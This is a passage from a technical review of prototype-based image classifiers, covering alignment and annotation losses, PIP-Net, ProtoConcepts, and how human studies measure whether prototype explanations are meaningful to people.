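|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.0% | 23.7% | 35.3% | 28.4% |
| Random rectangles | 16.7% | 5.0% | 35.2% | 28.3% |
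| Alignment loss | 18.3% | 2.9% | 21.8% | 1.7% |
| Both | 8.5% | 1.7% | 12.5% | 1.3% |

With both changes, accuracy on unaltered photographs stayed within 0.1 points of the ordinary network on both datasets. The second pass makes training about 40% longer. The rectangles alone helped a good deal on birds but not on cars, so the loss term seems more reliable.

A large gain is unsurprising, since the loss and the benchmark both measure how changing pixels outside the marked region affects the map. The benchmark doesn't measure whether people find the marked region meaningful.

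A good score may also have little to do with a network's loss terms. TesNet's similarity scores fell by only 3.4% without the alignment loss. When Sacha and colleagues removed TesNet's own orthogonality and separation terms, the scores fell by 1.6%. They suggest that TesNet is robust because of its similarity function.

### What people can do with the explanations

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran the first human studies of ProtoPNet, with 50 online participants per study. In one study, participants saw a bird photograph, the predicted class and the matching prototypes, and judged whether the prediction was right. They accepted 73.2% of the correct predictions but also 53.6% of the wrong ones. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. The study had no comparison group without explanations, so it doesn't show how much of the misplaced trust the explanations caused.

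In another study, participants saw explanations for four possible classes and had to pick the correct class. They succeeded for 54.5% of photographs with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree, compared with 25% for guessing. The network had classified all the photographs correctly, so participants' mistakes were not due to wrong predictions by the network.

Participants also rated how similar each prototype looked to the region it matched. For ProtoTree, the correlation between these ratings and the network's scores was close to zero (0.06). For ProtoPNet it was −0.25 in one study and −0.52 in another, but judging by the p-values, each was calculated from only ten data points. With so few points, a correlation must exceed about 0.63 in size to be significant, so the ProtoPNet results are weak evidence.

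Participants still preferred a model with explanations unless one without them was at least 6.2 points more accurate for a low-risk task, or 10.9 points for a high-risk one. Many prototype networks lose less accuracy than that. But people who accept half of the wrong predictions may also overestimate how much the explanations help them.

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, criticise HIVE for asking for fine-grained ratings and for marking regions with boxes that can include irrelevant areas. They outlined the active region more closely and asked online workers three simpler questions about photographs of birds, cars, and cats and dogs:

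- Does the prototype show a relevant part of the object?
- Does it resemble the region it matched in a new photograph?
- Which class did the network predict?

| Network | Prototypes judged acceptable | Matches judged similar | Predictions guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | Not tested |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
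| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |

The first two columns show the semantic gap without crafted noise. Nearly all of TesNet's prototypes look sensible on their own, but people saw a resemblance in fewer than half of its matches. Projection ensures that a prototype is a real image patch, which helps the prototype look sensible but doesn't help its matches resemble it.

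SPARROW is the most direct test of the loss terms because it adds two to ProtoPNet. One makes prototypes less similar to each other, and the other draws them closer to the images. SPARROW did worse than ProtoPNet on all three questions. TesNet, which has an orthogonality term, did better on the first two. The networks differ in other ways, so neither result isolates the effect of a term, but SPARROW shows that adding such terms does not always help.

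The 96.0% for ProtoPNet is much higher than Kim and colleagues' 54.5%, but the two studies set different tasks. Davoodi and colleagues showed participants the ten most active prototypes with a class number and a relative confidence beside each, so a participant could add up the numbers without looking at the bird. The high score shows that people can read ProtoPNet's scores, whereas Kim and colleagues tested whether people can judge the visual evidence behind them.

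Davoodi and colleagues also left out photographs for which the ten prototypes did not reproduce the network's decision. On birds, ten prototypes reproduced only 12% of ProtoPool's decisions, and 100 of its 202 prototypes reproduced 39%. So although ProtoPool has a small total number of prototypes, its explanations were not short.

FLINT's apparently better results come from an easier test. Parekh and colleagues surveyed 20 people, most of them young and technically trained, about ten attributes learned from QuickDraw sketches. For each attribute, they showed respondents example images, the patterns that optimisation brought out, and a description the researchers had written. Respondents agreed with correct descriptions 77.5% of the time and rejected deliberately wrong ones 83.7%.

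These percentages fit 120 answers about six correct descriptions and 80 about four wrong ones, so a single confusing attribute could change either result a lot. The survey shows that people can recognise a pattern once someone names it, but not that they would find it themselves or that it helps them predict what the network will do. Parekh and colleagues didn't survey people about a version of FLINT without the extra loss terms, so the result can't be attributed to those terms.

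Automatic scores are cheaper than surveys, but they may not measure the same thing. Kim and colleagues compared three such scores with participants' answers and found almost no relationship. They made this comparison only for GradCAM, a heat-map method for ordinary classifiers, so the consistency and stability scores of prototype networks might match people's answers more closely.

### PIP-Net's alignment loss

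*PIP-Net* attributes the semantic gap to loss terms that rely on class labels, such as the cluster term that could merge the sun and the dog in its cartoon example. PIP-Net therefore first trains its prototypes without labels:

1. Create two altered versions of a photograph, using only changes after which people would still find the versions similar.
2. For each patch, compute a softmax over all $D$ prototypes, which gives the probability that the patch belongs to each one.
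3. Compare the probabilities for the same patch in the two versions, $z'_{hw}$ and $z''_{hw}$, across the $H\times W$ grid:

$$\mathcal L_A=-\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}\log\big(z'_{hw}\cdot z''_{hw}\big)$$

With three prototypes, suppose the probabilities for a patch are (0.9, 0.1, 0) in one version and (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) in the other. Their dot product is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the probabilities are (0.5, 0.5, 0) in both versions, they match exactly, but the loss is still 0.69. The loss reaches zero only if the same prototype has probability 1 in both versions, so the term favours clear assignments as well as stable ones.

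Assigning every patch to a single prototype would also make the alignment loss zero. PIP-Net prevents this with a tanh term that penalizes unused prototypes. The alignment term has a weight of 5 and the tanh term a weight of 2. After ten epochs, training continues for 60 more with a classification loss, also weighted 2.

The alignment loss brings human judgement into training because people choose the alterations. If these included JPEG compression, the loss would push the network to ignore it. But the loss only compares two versions of the same patch, so a network that assigned every sun and every dog to one prototype would satisfy it perfectly. Only the tanh term works against this, by requiring the other prototypes to appear as well.

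PIP-Net's purity scores, which compare a prototype's ten best matches, suggest that these two terms alone are not enough. With a ResNet encoder, purity was only 0.29 after the label-free stage, lower than ProtoPNet's, and rose to 0.65 after full training. With a ConvNeXt encoder, it rose from 0.60 to 0.93 over the same stages. The encoder mattered almost as much as the classification stage. Purity can be too strict, since a prototype for "anything bright blue" is easy to understand but doesn't correspond to one body part.

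The ten best matches may also not show what a prototype responds to more weakly. *Tell me why* avoids this by randomly sampling 50 images in which a prototype influenced the prediction. On average, 86% of a prototype's images fitted one human category, and 17 of the 77 prototypes were fully consistent. The study did not test whether the explanations help people assess a prediction.

*DisParQ* (2026), which learns part concepts for large pretrained vision models without labels, compares its prototypes with PIP-Net's. In three surveys of 40 people each, participants rated DisParQ's prototypes as significantly more consistent. The surveys showed the patches that most strongly activated each prototype, so they have the same limitation as purity. In a second task, participants tried to find the region where the network had located a prototype, which is closer to how someone would use an explanation.

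### Markings and labels from people

A more direct way to give prototypes human meaning is to have people mark the relevant parts of the training images. IAIA-BL, a version of ProtoPNet for breast masses in mammograms, uses radiologists' markings for this purpose. A simple annotation loss has the form

$$\mathcal L_{ann}=\sum_{i,j}\|m_i\odot s_{ij}\|_2$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the similarity map of prototype $j$ for image $i$, $m_i$ is 0 inside the expert's marking and 1 outside, and $\odot$ multiplies the two cell by cell. If a prototype has a similarity of 2.0 inside the marking and similarities of 0.6 and 0.8 in two cells outside it, only the two outside cells contribute to the loss, which is 1.0.

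Such a term discourages prototypes that rely on the background, as does the mask-based loss in Lin and Wright's network. The term doesn't determine what a prototype means, because one that stays on a tumour's edge could respond to its shape or brightness. It also acts on the same coarse map that Gautam and colleagues found misleading. A cell inside the marking can depend on pixels outside it, so the map can look right while the network uses the wrong evidence. Combining the term with Sacha and colleagues' alignment loss would address both problems.

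*Personalized Interpretability* (2025) uses human feedback only for prototypes that confuse people. Users decide whether a prototype is inconsistent. If it is, they label each of its patches as one of two concepts, and the method splits the prototype accordingly. Users then judge whether each new prototype is more consistent than the old one. This directly addresses prototypes with mixed meanings, but users' agreement that a prototype is consistent doesn't show that the network uses it sensibly.

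People also have to agree on what counts as one concept. *This looks like what?* points out that a barb is part of a feather, which is part of a wing, which is part of a bird, and that the field has no rule for choosing among these levels.

### Several images for each prototype

A single patch can be ambiguous even if the network uses it consistently. *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) therefore replaces each prototype vector with a ball in the latent space and shows several training patches from inside it. Its method, ProtoConcepts, needs no projection.

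With $d$ for the distance from a patch to the ball's centre and $r$ for a learned size, the similarity is

$$s=\log\frac{u+1}{u+\varepsilon},\qquad u=\max(d^2,r)$$

Suppose $r$ is 0.04 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. Patches at squared distances of 0.01 and 0.04 both score 3.03, while a patch at 0.16 scores 1.92. All patches inside the ball match the prototype equally well, so any of them can represent it.

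One loss term sums the squared radii of the balls, $\sum_j r_j^2$, to keep them small. A cluster term pulls each image towards the $k$ nearest prototypes of its class instead of only the nearest, so that more balls contain training patches. For ProtoPNet, Ma and colleagues set $k$ to ten, which is also the number of prototypes per class, so the term pulls every prototype towards some patch of every image in its class. This keeps prototypes in use but may discourage them from representing parts that are often hidden.

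The initial size of the balls matters too. When Ma and colleagues added the method to ProtoPool, an initial size of 4.0 left 61 of 202 balls with any training patches, and accuracy was 81.5% after the empty balls were removed. An initial size of 4.5 left 188 balls and an accuracy of 85.2%. Larger balls are more likely to contain training patches, but those patches may have little in common.

The extra images can correct a user's first impression. For a male ruby-throated hummingbird, ProtoPNet's single patch suggested that the network had recognised the red throat. ProtoConcepts' patches included birds without a red throat, which suggested a broader pattern involving the grey head and its transition to the body.

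Ma and colleagues tested this benefit with ten photographs. Online participants saw explanations for the network's two most likely classes and chose the one they thought it had predicted. They were right 62.1% of the time with ProtoConcepts and 51.5% with ProtoPNet, a statistically significant difference. Guessing would give 50%. The two networks were about equally accurate on the bird dataset.

Showing more images therefore helped, but people would score 62.1% if they knew the answers to about a quarter of the questions and guessed the rest. The task was hard because the second most likely class is often a similar species. *ProDG* (2026), which generates prototype images for existing classifiers, instead asked people to choose between explanations from the most strongly activated classes and explanations from random classes. That task is easier, but its results are weaker evidence of whether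 an explanation helps in the close cases where a user most needs it.
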